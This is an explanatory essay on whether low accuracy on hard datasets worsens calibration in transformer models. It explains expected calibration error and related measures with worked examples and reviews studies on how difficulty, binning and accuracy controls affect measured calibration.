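# Does lower accuracy on hard datasets cause worse calibration in transformer models?

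## What do accuracy, confidence and calibration mean, and what does the hypothesis say?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all current language models and many image classifiers. Given a question with a definite answer, it produces an answer and, in some form, a probability that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the model is right. It matters whenever somebody acts on the probability. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes only its low-confidence images to a physician, so the physician never sees the images it gets wrong with high confidence.

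Calibration often looks worse on datasets where models make more mistakes. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained T5, a transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, the dataset that supplied its training examples, T5 was right 86.5% of the time and its average confidence was 94.9%. On ANLI, whose makers wrote questions to defeat existing models, accuracy fell to 31.3% while average confidence fell only to 85.6%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from 8 points to 54. Whether this means that difficulty itself makes models miscalibrated depends on what "difficulty" and "calibration" mean, and on how strong a claim one makes.

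### Measuring calibration

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct on a given dataset. Confidence is the probability the model gives that its own answer is correct. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, then define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

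Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, in other words, 80 should be right. Nobody can check this condition exactly, because a finite test contains few answers with precisely the same confidence. The usual workaround is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and to compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by bin size:

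$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. The sum is easy to do by hand for ten invented answers sorted into three bins of equal width.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
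| 0 to 1/3 | 0.20 wrong, 0.30 right | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.40 wrong, 0.50 right, 0.50 wrong, 0.60 right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.80 right, 0.90 right, 0.90 wrong, 1.00 right | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.11, or 11%. Zero would be perfect.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also report mean confidence minus accuracy. This difference is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. The ten answers have a mean confidence of 0.61 and an accuracy of 0.60, so their overconfidence is only 0.01. It is this small because the underconfident bottom bin and the overconfident top bin nearly cancel. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of this difference,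 and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. This is the case for T5 on ANLI, where confidence of 85.58% minus accuracy of 31.31% is 54.27 points, exactly the ECE that Chen and colleagues report. Using a signed version of ECE, *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) found that image transformers were more accurate but less confident than older convolutional networks.

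A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may reflect only a few answers.

Researchers divide answers into bins in different ways. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Chen and colleagues used 100 bins with an equal number of answers in each. Michael and colleagues added a separate bin for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. Other researchers replace the average gap with a root-mean-square, which gives large gaps more weight. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

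The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the ten answers score 0.221. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs and equal confidence in two, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

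Researchers sometimes conflate discrimination and calibration. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that calibration "degrades systematically with dataset difficulty" in medical question answering, but it bases this on AUROC, which measures discrimination. AUROC was 0.891 on a dataset where the model's accuracy was 80.8% and 0.781 where accuracy was 72.2%. It collapsed on a third dataset, where accuracy was 14.8% and confidence no longer distinguished good answers from bad. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Halving every value would leave AUROC unchanged but could change ECE a great deal.

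### Calibration without accuracy

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be bad at its task. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 30%. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of answers ties, so its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to trust. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) makes the same point with an example of 70 negative and 30 positive cases. A classifier that labels every case negative with a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but misses every positive.

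When confidence is the largest of several class probabilities, low accuracy can slightly limit calibration. The largest of three probabilities that sum to 1 is at least a third, so a three-way classifier with an accuracy of 31.3% cannot reach zero ECE. It could come within about two points, though, and T5 on ANLI was 54 points away. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) derives a theoretical limit at high accuracy instead. Below a critical accuracy, a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing any accuracy, but above it, perfect calibration is impossible.

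### Where a transformer's confidence comes from

A classifier such as BERT or RoBERTa, the two transformers that Desai and Durrett (2020) studied in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, ends in a layer that gives one raw score $z_k$ (a "logit") to each possible class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the largest of them serves as the model's confidence.

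Large language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so they assign probabilities to tokens. This is convenient for multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model such options and read off the probability of each letter. They stress that the model has to see the options first. Otherwise it spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and no single number gives the probability of that answer. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, instead computed the model's probability for the text of each candidate answer and rescaled the results to sum to 1.

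For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability of "True" as the confidence and called it P(True). They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. P(IK) is estimated before any particular answer exists, so it differs slightly from confidence in a given answer.

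The companies behind many commercial models do not release token probabilities, so researchers ask the models to state their confidence, which is called verbalized confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted four reasoning models for an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 100. Huang and colleagues caution that researchers still understand little about whether such scores reflect anything inside the model. The scores do depend on the wording of the prompt. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested o3 on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, and found a calibration error of 24% at an accuracy of 96.7%. When they also asked the model to explain its confidence score, the error fell to 9% and accuracy stayed at about 97%.

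Finally, sampling-based confidence is the share of answers that agree with the most frequent one when a model is asked the same question many times. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives this measure some support. It ranked a small Llama model's answers to competition mathematics problems by frequency and found that accuracy fell roughly steadily from the most common answer downwards. However, sampling requires much more computation. Han and colleagues put it at about 100 times that of a single pass and did not attempt it on their hardest questions.

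Temperature scaling can reduce miscalibration after training, whatever the cause. It divides all of a model's raw scores by a single number $T$, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. Because every score is divided by the same number, the highest-scoring answer stays the same and so does accuracy. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one image classifier (a convolutional network, not a transformer).

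However, a correction fitted on one dataset may fail on another of different difficulty. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections learned on GSM8K, a dataset of mathematics questions, consistently improved calibration on a harder variant, while corrections learned on the harder variant generally made calibration on GSM8K worse.

### Three meanings of "hard"

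A "hard dataset", without further qualification, is one on which the model being tested gets many answers wrong. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) defines difficulty as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, so a difficulty of 10 corresponds to an accuracy of about 9%. Difficulty in this sense depends on the model, so the same questions are easier for a stronger one.

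People also call a dataset hard when humans find it hard. Benchmark makers rely on this when they collect questions from doctoral researchers or sort questions by school grade. But human difficulty is a poor guide to which questions models get wrong. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates the difficulty of questions from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. It uses a statistical model from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$, where $\theta$ is the language model's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. The estimates of $\beta$ mostly had little or no positive correlation with human measures of difficulty. For example, the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation with $\beta$ of 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition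 problems.

A dataset can also be hard because its makers kept the examples that models got wrong. ImageNet-A consists of images that people recognize easily but the network ResNet-50 misclassified. HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense sentence completion, exploits statistical biases of pre-trained language models, and ANLI was built over repeated rounds in which people wrote examples to fool a model. This selection partly explains the low accuracy on such datasets, and it may also partly explain high ECE.

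A dataset can be hard in one of these senses but not in another. A graduate-level physics test may be hard for people and easy for a current model, while ImageNet-A is easy for people and hard for models. High ECE on "hard" data may therefore result from how the examples were selected, or from a change in subject matter, rather than from low accuracy.

### Three strengths of the hypothesis

In its weakest form, the hypothesis is that a given model's ECE correlates with accuracy, and is higher on datasets where accuracy is lower. Mei and colleagues report this kind of pattern in reasoning models, which were well calibrated on knowledge-retrieval tasks and poorly calibrated on tasks that require specialist expertise. Their explanation is that high accuracy often masks overconfidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also cites the finding that calibration is worse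 on more complex and unfamiliar tasks. But Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for all the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection, and saw no noticeable correlation.

A fair test of the correlation needs many datasets, with the same model, source of confidence and binning throughout. Comparing different models on one dataset is a different test and can give the opposite result. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.9% for an old, simple network and 16.5% for a deeper, more accurate one. Even a strong correlation would leave the cause open, because part of it is arithmetic. When a model's confidence is always $q$ and its accuracy $a$ is lower, ECE is $q - a$, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) points out.

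A stronger form of the hypothesis is that making a task harder raises ECE. Comparing benchmarks cannot settle this, because they differ in subject, format and origin as well as in difficulty. A proper test has to change the difficulty and keep everything else the same. Michael and colleagues built one in which a model guesses the age at which a person will die and states its confidence that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Narrowing the window makes the task harder without changing its nature. The claim gains support if ECE rises as the window narrows, and fails if confidence falls as fast as accuracy. However, some models are underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones (the hard-easy effect), so their ECE could be lowest at intermediate difficulty.

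The strongest form of the hypothesis is that low accuracy itself causes calibration error. A model that is often wrong but still well calibrated would show that low accuracy is not sufficient to cause it. So would any intervention that removes most of the calibration error without raising accuracy. Support for this form would have to come from cases where accuracy falls and nothing prevents confidence from falling too, yet a gap still opens between them.

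The main rival explanation is that calibration worsens because confidence doesn't change with the difficulty of the dataset. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) compared three ways of extracting confidence from language models detecting hate speech. Each method's scores stayed within a fixed range on both easy and hard datasets. Methods with a low range were well calibrated on hard datasets, and those with a high range on easy ones. If low accuracy alone worsened calibration, the low-range methods should also have been worse calibrated on the hard datasets.

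Han and colleagues ran a similar check. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, OpenAI's o1 model answered 8% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 83%. Replacing its stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100 reduced the error to 45%. The random numbers carried no information about which answers were right, but they were lower on average than the model's stated confidence. Calibration error on hard data can therefore fall because confidence is lower overall, even if the model is no better at recognizing when it is wrong.

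### Do the errors sit at the extremes?

The hypothesis is often accompanied by the claim that hard data worsens calibration most in the highest and lowest confidence bins. There is some direct evidence for the highest bins. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and found that almost all were worst calibrated in the two bins for high and very high confidence. Claude 4.5 Opus was an exception, off by only 0.05 in its top bin. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* also notes that harder mathematics datasets expose high-confidence errors more often.

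A bin with a large gap may contribute little to ECE, because its contribution also depends on how many answers it holds. Among the ten invented answers, the bottom bin has the widest gap, 0.25, but the top bin contributes more because it holds twice as many answers. In Desai and Durrett's data, the low-confidence bins had an accuracy of zero, which looks bad on a reliability diagram, but they held so few examples that they hardly affected ECE.

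"Lowest" can also mean either the lowest score or the lowest confidence, and the two can differ. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), models scored the probability that a report contains an inconsistency. A score near 0 means the model is confident that the report has no inconsistency, so both ends of the scale are high confidence. All but one of the models placed 80 to 98% of their scores in the two end bins, so their ECE largely measured how closely those extreme scores matched the actual rate of inconsistencies. The match was close for the stronger BERT models, which had an ECE of about 0.03. The general-purpose models Gemma and Llama had equally extreme scores but much larger gaps between scores and actual rates, so having most scores at the ends does not by itself produce a high ECE.

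To support the claim about extremes, a study would have to report the gap and the number of answers in every bin for the same model on easier and harder data. It would also have to show that the end bins account for most of the increase in ECE. If the gaps in the middle bins grew just as much, the claim would fail even though overall ECE rose.

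## How much of the link comes from the way calibration error is calculated?

ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so when an overconfident model's accuracy falls, its ECE rises unless its confidence falls too. This alone can produce a strong correlation between low accuracy and high ECE. The miscalibration is still real, because a model that is right half the time at 90% confidence will mislead anyone who relies on its answers. But a higher ECE doesn't mean that the model's confidence has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some smaller effects come from measurement alone, for example when bins hold too few answers.

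### When confidence does not change

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$. All its answers fall in one bin, so

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|.$$

Each right answer contributes $(1-q)^2$ to the Brier score and each wrong one contributes $q^2$. Right answers make up a share $a$ of the total, so

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q).$$

Here are both measures for a model whose confidence is always 0.9 and for one whose confidence is always 0.5.

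| Accuracy | ECE at confidence 0.9 | Brier at confidence 0.9 | ECE at confidence 0.5 | Brier at confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

ECE measures the gap between accuracy and confidence, so low accuracy goes with high ECE only where confidence is high. At a confidence of 0.9, every point of accuracy lost below 0.9 adds a point to ECE, but at a confidence of 0.5, ECE falls as accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and rises only after that. The hate-speech results in *Don't Go To Extremes* fit this, since the methods with low scores were the well-calibrated ones on hard datasets.

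Real confidence varies from answer to answer, but much of the dependence remains. Over a whole dataset, mean confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the same difference in each bin:

$$\overline{\text{conf}} - a = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

ECE adds up the absolute values of the same terms, so it is never smaller than $|\overline{\text{conf}} - a|$. If a model is right 10% of the time and its mean confidence is 80%, its ECE is at least 70 points, however its confidence varies across answers. The same limit applies to the random-number test by Han and colleagues. Random scores between 0 and 100 average about 50, and o1's accuracy was 8%, so the calibration error had to be at least about 42%, and it was 45%.

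A highly accurate model can't be very overconfident on average, because its mean confidence can exceed its accuracy $a$ by at most its error rate, $1-a$. This limit is 5 points at 95% accuracy and 90 points at 10% accuracy. A model that is always certain reaches the limit, and its ECE and Brier score both equal $1-a$.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* extends the argument to confidence that differs between right and wrong answers. Write $\mu_1$ for the mean confidence of right answers and $\mu_0$ for that of wrong ones. Then

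$$\overline{\text{conf}} - a = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1).$$

If the model is overconfident in every bin, this difference equals ECE. For example, with $\mu_1 = 0.95$ and $\mu_0 = 0.85$, ECE is 0.13 at an accuracy of 0.8 and 0.58 at an accuracy of 0.3. ECE rises because more of the answers are wrong, even though the model's mean confidence in right answers and in wrong answers stays the same.

By the same equation, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ fixed at those values, mean confidence equals accuracy only when accuracy is $0.85/0.90$, or about 94%. The model therefore isn't equally well calibrated in both cases, and the difference in ECE isn't just a product of how ECE is calculated. To stay calibrated on harder data, a model usually has to become less confident even in its correct answers.

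### The lower limit on confidence in multiple-choice tests

The largest of $K$ option probabilities is at least $1/K$, so when accuracy $a$ is below $1/K$, ECE is at least $1/K - a$. For example, 30% accuracy on two-option questions means an ECE of at least 20 percentage points. This lower bound shrinks quickly as options are added, because it can't exceed $1/K$.

In practice, the lower limit on confidence explains little of the calibration error on hard benchmarks. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* reports that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 18.7% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. The model's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 63.7, and the limit would account for only about 6 points of that. Even those points assume a limit that verbalized confidence doesn't have, since a model can state a confidence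 of zero. Accuracy well below chance is also rare unless something about the questions draws the model towards wrong options.

With many classes, low accuracy puts almost no lower limit on ECE. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, describe a classifier that is always wrong but gives its chosen class a probability only slightly above $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, its confidence is about 0.001 and its accuracy is zero, so its ECE is about 0.001. Its Brier score is about one millionth when calculated only from the confidence in the chosen class, but almost 1 when calculated from all 1,000 probabilities, which shows how poor the predictions are.

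### Small bins and wrong marks

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a finite test. Suppose a bin holds $n$ answers, all with confidence $p$, and each has probability $p$ of being right. The share of right answers will still differ from $p$ by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that. For 100 answers, it is about 0.040 at 50% accuracy and 0.024 at 90%, so the less accurate model looks worse calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated.

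Minderer and colleagues prove that this bias depends on accuracy, using a version of ECE that squares the gap in each bin. The expected squared gap in a sample is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed gap. That variance is the bias. Let $\alpha$ be the accuracy in a bin of $n$ answers, $\delta$ the difference in mean confidence between its right and wrong answers, and $V$ the variance of confidence within it. The bias is then

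$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-2\delta) + V}{n}.$$

Within a narrow bin, $\delta$ and $V$ are small, so the bias mostly follows $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which peaks at 50% accuracy. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each and increases the bias. Wide bins have a separate bias that lowers ECE, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

Minderer and colleagues compared convolutional image classifiers from one family, BiT, after temperature scaling. ECE had a nearly linear relationship with error rate, but whether it rose or fell as error increased depended on the number of bins used to calculate it.

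Chance variation inflates ECE more on small datasets. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If they were split into ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy near 50% in every bin would have an ECE of about 9 points. With 40,000 images and 100 bins, as in the tests by Minderer and colleagues, such a model would have an ECE of 2 points. That is still not negligible compared with the roughly 1.8 points they measured for one small BiT model.

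But small bins cannot explain the largest errors on hard datasets. The bias they cause shrinks again below 50% accuracy, so it is as small at 10% as at 90%. For ordinary ECE, the bias is also close to zero when a model is very overconfident, because chance then makes the gap larger or smaller without changing its sign, so it accounts for almost none of T5's 54-point gap on ANLI.

Marking errors can distort measured calibration more. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four language models on factual questions and later found that the automatic marker was biased against long answers. It marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong, often because the right name was inside a longer sentence. Better marking raised Mistral's measured accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0%. Since marking doesn't affect confidence, Mistral's measured overconfidence would fall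 by the same 13 points. Strict marking on open-ended benchmarks can therefore make a wordy model look less accurate and more overconfident than it is.

### Comparing models at the same accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* examines how the way calibration error is calculated affects comparisons between models. It uses eight pairs of models. Three differ in size: Qwen2.5 (72 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (70 and 8 billion) and GPT-OSS (120 and 20 billion). The other five each compare a model with itself at two levels of reasoning, using three sizes of Qwen3 and two of GPT-OSS. Every model answered questions from five datasets. FreshQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro test reasoning. Confidence came from verbalized scores, P(True) and agreement among ten sampled answers.

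Averaging the results for each pair of models on each dataset gives 40 points. Across these points, the difference in accuracy between the two models had a correlation of −0.670 with the difference in their ECE (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45), so a larger advantage in accuracy tended to go with a lower relative ECE. Some pairs share a model, so the points are not fully independent and the interval may be too narrow. The correlation also compares different models on the same questions, while the hypothesis is about how one model's calibration varies across questions.

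The paper proposes three ways of controlling for accuracy, which it calls accuracy-controlled evaluation, or ACE:

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. A median of 78% of questions survived this, and never fewer than 55%.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps every answer but changes its weight, so that the more accurate model's weighted accuracy matches the other's.
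- Candidate-aligned comparison has both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of one answer from each.

For distribution alignment, let $a_A$ be the accuracy of the stronger model and $a_B$ that of the weaker. Each of the stronger model's answers gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} a_B/a_A & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

On TriviaQA, for instance, the larger Qwen2.5 model was right 71.7% of the time, and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 20.6. The smaller one was right 41.4% of the time and had an ECE of 32.8. Reweighting the larger model's answers to an accuracy of 41.4% raises its ECE to 40.0, which makes the smaller model look better calibrated.

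Such reversals were common, occurring in 265 of the 720 comparisons (three controls, two metrics, three sources of confidence, eight pairs and five datasets). Of these reversals, 122 also appeared in at least 95% of the random resamples of the questions. For ECE, at least one of the three controls reversed the ranking in 71.7% of the 120 combinations of pair, dataset and confidence source. That percentage is higher because each combination had three chances to reverse. It fell to 25.8% under a stricter test, which required both the original and the controlled difference to be clearly distinguishable from zero.

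### Does the control penalize calibrated models?

Distribution alignment can make a calibrated model miscalibrated, so a reversal under this control doesn't show that the original ranking was misleading. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right. Its ECE is zero. To lower its accuracy to 0.5, distribution alignment gives each right answer a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 80 right answers then count as 50, and so do the 20 wrong ones. Confidence is still 0.8, so ECE rises to 0.3.

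A weaker model with an accuracy of 0.5 and a constant confidence of 0.7 is overconfident by 0.2. After reweighting, its calibration error is 0.2 and the calibrated model's is 0.3, so the weaker model now ranks first. In this case the original ranking, with the calibrated model first, was correct.

Constant confidence is an extreme case, but some variation in confidence doesn't fix the method. If the calibrated model instead gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.7, its ECE after reweighting is still 0.28. Reweighting adds no calibration error only if confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

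Instance alignment has a similar problem because it also selects answers by whether they were right. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated on 100 questions. The strong one has 80% confidence on every question and 80% accuracy, the weak one has 50% for both, and the strong model gets right everything that the weak one does. Both are then right on 50 questions and wrong on 20. Accuracy on these 70 questions is 71%, so the strong model's ECE rises from zero to 9 points and the weak model's to 21. Instance alignment would therefore favour the strong model, while distribution alignment would favour the weak one.

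Statisticians call the underlying problem label shift, which means that the proportions of the classes change while the examples within each class stay the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that reweighting data by class always produces label shift. In distribution alignment, the two classes are right and wrong answers.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that even the best possible predictor loses its calibration when class proportions change. In the paper's simulation, two classes start out equally common, and then one rises to 80% of the data. Cases that the predictor had correctly given a probability of about 0.5 now belong to the more common class about 80% of the time. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) likewise found that calibration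 error generally grew as class proportions moved away from those in the development data.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also give the correction for a known shift. If $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the weights of right and wrong answers, a confidence of $c$ should become

$$c' = \frac{w_1 c}{w_1 c + w_0(1-c)}.$$

For the calibrated model above, this lowers 0.8 to 0.5 and brings ECE back to zero. Distribution alignment changes the proportions but not the confidence, so it compares the model's confidence with an accuracy that confidence was not meant to match.

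*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* states that its weights assume confidence stays comparable among right answers, and among wrong ones, when accuracy changes. A calibrated model would generally violate this assumption on harder questions because, as explained earlier, its confidence in right answers should fall too. Reweighting instead imitates a dataset with more of the same questions that the model already got wrong. This is useful because some benchmark makers choose questions in much that way. But it doesn't show which of two models is better calibrated on the questions they actually answered, so the paper's advice to report distribution alignment by default seems too strong.

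Candidate alignment avoids this objection because it doesn't discard or reweight answers based on whether they were right. But it measures something different, since a model that judges its own answers well may judge another model's badly. The paper treats this comparison as a diagnostic, not as a substitute for calibration on a model's own answers.

### Alternatives to controlling for accuracy

Other researchers have looked for measures that accuracy does not affect. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, studied a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses BERT to pick out an answer. They resampled its predictions to accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%, and ECE before any recalibration fell as accuracy rose. Their own measure, MacroCE, stayed much more stable. It averages the error on right answers and the error on wrong answers, and gives the two equal weight however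 many there are of each:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-\mu_1) + \mu_0\bigr].$$

The contrast also appears on real datasets. The system was trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, and its accuracy fell from 32.9% on that dataset to 12.4% on SQuAD. ECE rose from 27.1 to 41.7, while MacroCE fell from 43.6 to 39.5.

However, MacroCE depends only on $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers, so it measures discrimination. Giving every answer the same confidence results in a MacroCE of exactly 50 points, whether or not that confidence matches accuracy. When Si and colleagues gave every answer on Natural Questions a confidence equal to the accuracy on held-out data, ECE fell from 30.4 to 2.0, but MacroCE worsened from 44.5 to 50. They acknowledge that a middling confidence is sometimes the right one to report.

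Cacioli uses a different measure, which divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. The result is 0 when confidence is uninformative. On TriviaQA it ranged from 0.151 for the most accurate of the four models to 0.300 for the least accurate. The rank correlation between this measure and accuracy was −0.80 on TriviaQA but zero on Natural Questions, and four models are too few to establish a relationship. An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse relationship, which disappeared after the grading of answers was corrected. When each model sampled words more randomly, its accuracy fell, but the measure barely changed for three of the four.

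Psychologists use a related ratio to measure how well people judge their own decisions. It compares $d'$, which measures how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart, with meta-$d'$, the value of $d'$ that would explain the person's confidence ratings if they used all the available evidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) lists the ratio among the measures that adjust for task performance. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-$d'$ for AI systems where possible, but reports that recent work has challenged the claim that the ratio is independent of performance. Cacioli points out that open-ended questions don't involve a choice between two alternatives, and that applying this framework to them anyway makes the ratio close to 1 by construction.

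None of these measures can replace ECE for this question. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy, so a score that ignores accuracy measures something else. Halving every confidence value would not change Cacioli's measure, provided the bins moved too, and it would not change AUROC either.

Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting calibration error together with a score that also reflects how informative the probabilities are, such as the full Brier score. Their example is a vision transformer with 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing all its confidence values with its accuracy on held-out images cut ECE from 9.42 to 0.18, compared with 2.59 for temperature scaling. But that replacement worsened the Brier score, multiplied by 100, from 22.7 to 27.5, while temperature scaling improved it to 22.0.

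Their approach rests on splitting such scores into a calibration error and a remainder. For constant confidence and right-or-wrong outcomes, the split is

$$\text{Brier} = (a-q)^2 + a(1-a).$$

In the Brier score, only the $(a-q)^2$ term measures miscalibration. The other term, $a(1-a)$, is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 10% or 90%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. We therefore can't treat a higher Brier score on a harder dataset as evidence of worse calibration without separating the two terms.

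When one model is tested on several datasets, a simpler check is to compare the change in its mean confidence with the change in its accuracy. From MNLI to ANLI, T5's mean confidence fell only about a sixth as much as its accuracy. Those two drops account arithmetically for all of the growth in its calibration gap, but they don't explain why confidence fell so little.

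## Do fine-tuned transformers lose calibration on harder or unfamiliar data?

Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large general dataset and trains it further on labelled examples of one task. Researchers then usually test it on data from the same source as those examples (in-distribution) and on data from a different source (out-of-distribution). Fine-tuned transformers tend to be less accurate and have a higher ECE on out-of-distribution data, but the rise in ECE isn't always proportional to the fall in accuracy. ECE can quadruple when accuracy drops by only four points, and it can stay level on a harder dataset if the model was trained on the same kind of data. In some recent image models, ECE falls as accuracy falls.

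### The older finding: more accurate but worse calibrated

The early worry about modern networks was that calibration worsened as accuracy improved. Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, they found newer networks more accurate but overconfident, and they varied one design choice at a time to see why. Making a ResNet (a kind of convolutional image network) deeper or wider could lower its error rate on CIFAR-100, but ECE grew substantially. Batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside a network during training, slightly improved accuracy and worsened calibration. So did reducing weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy.

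Guo and colleagues base their explanation on the training objective, which minimizes the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Once the network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still reduce this loss by raising its confidence. Moving $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss on an example from 0.105 to 0.010. The higher confidence carries over to test examples, including some that the network gets wrong. In one training run, the loss on test data rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse even as its accuracy improved. Guo and colleagues say that they cannot claim causality for any of these design choices.

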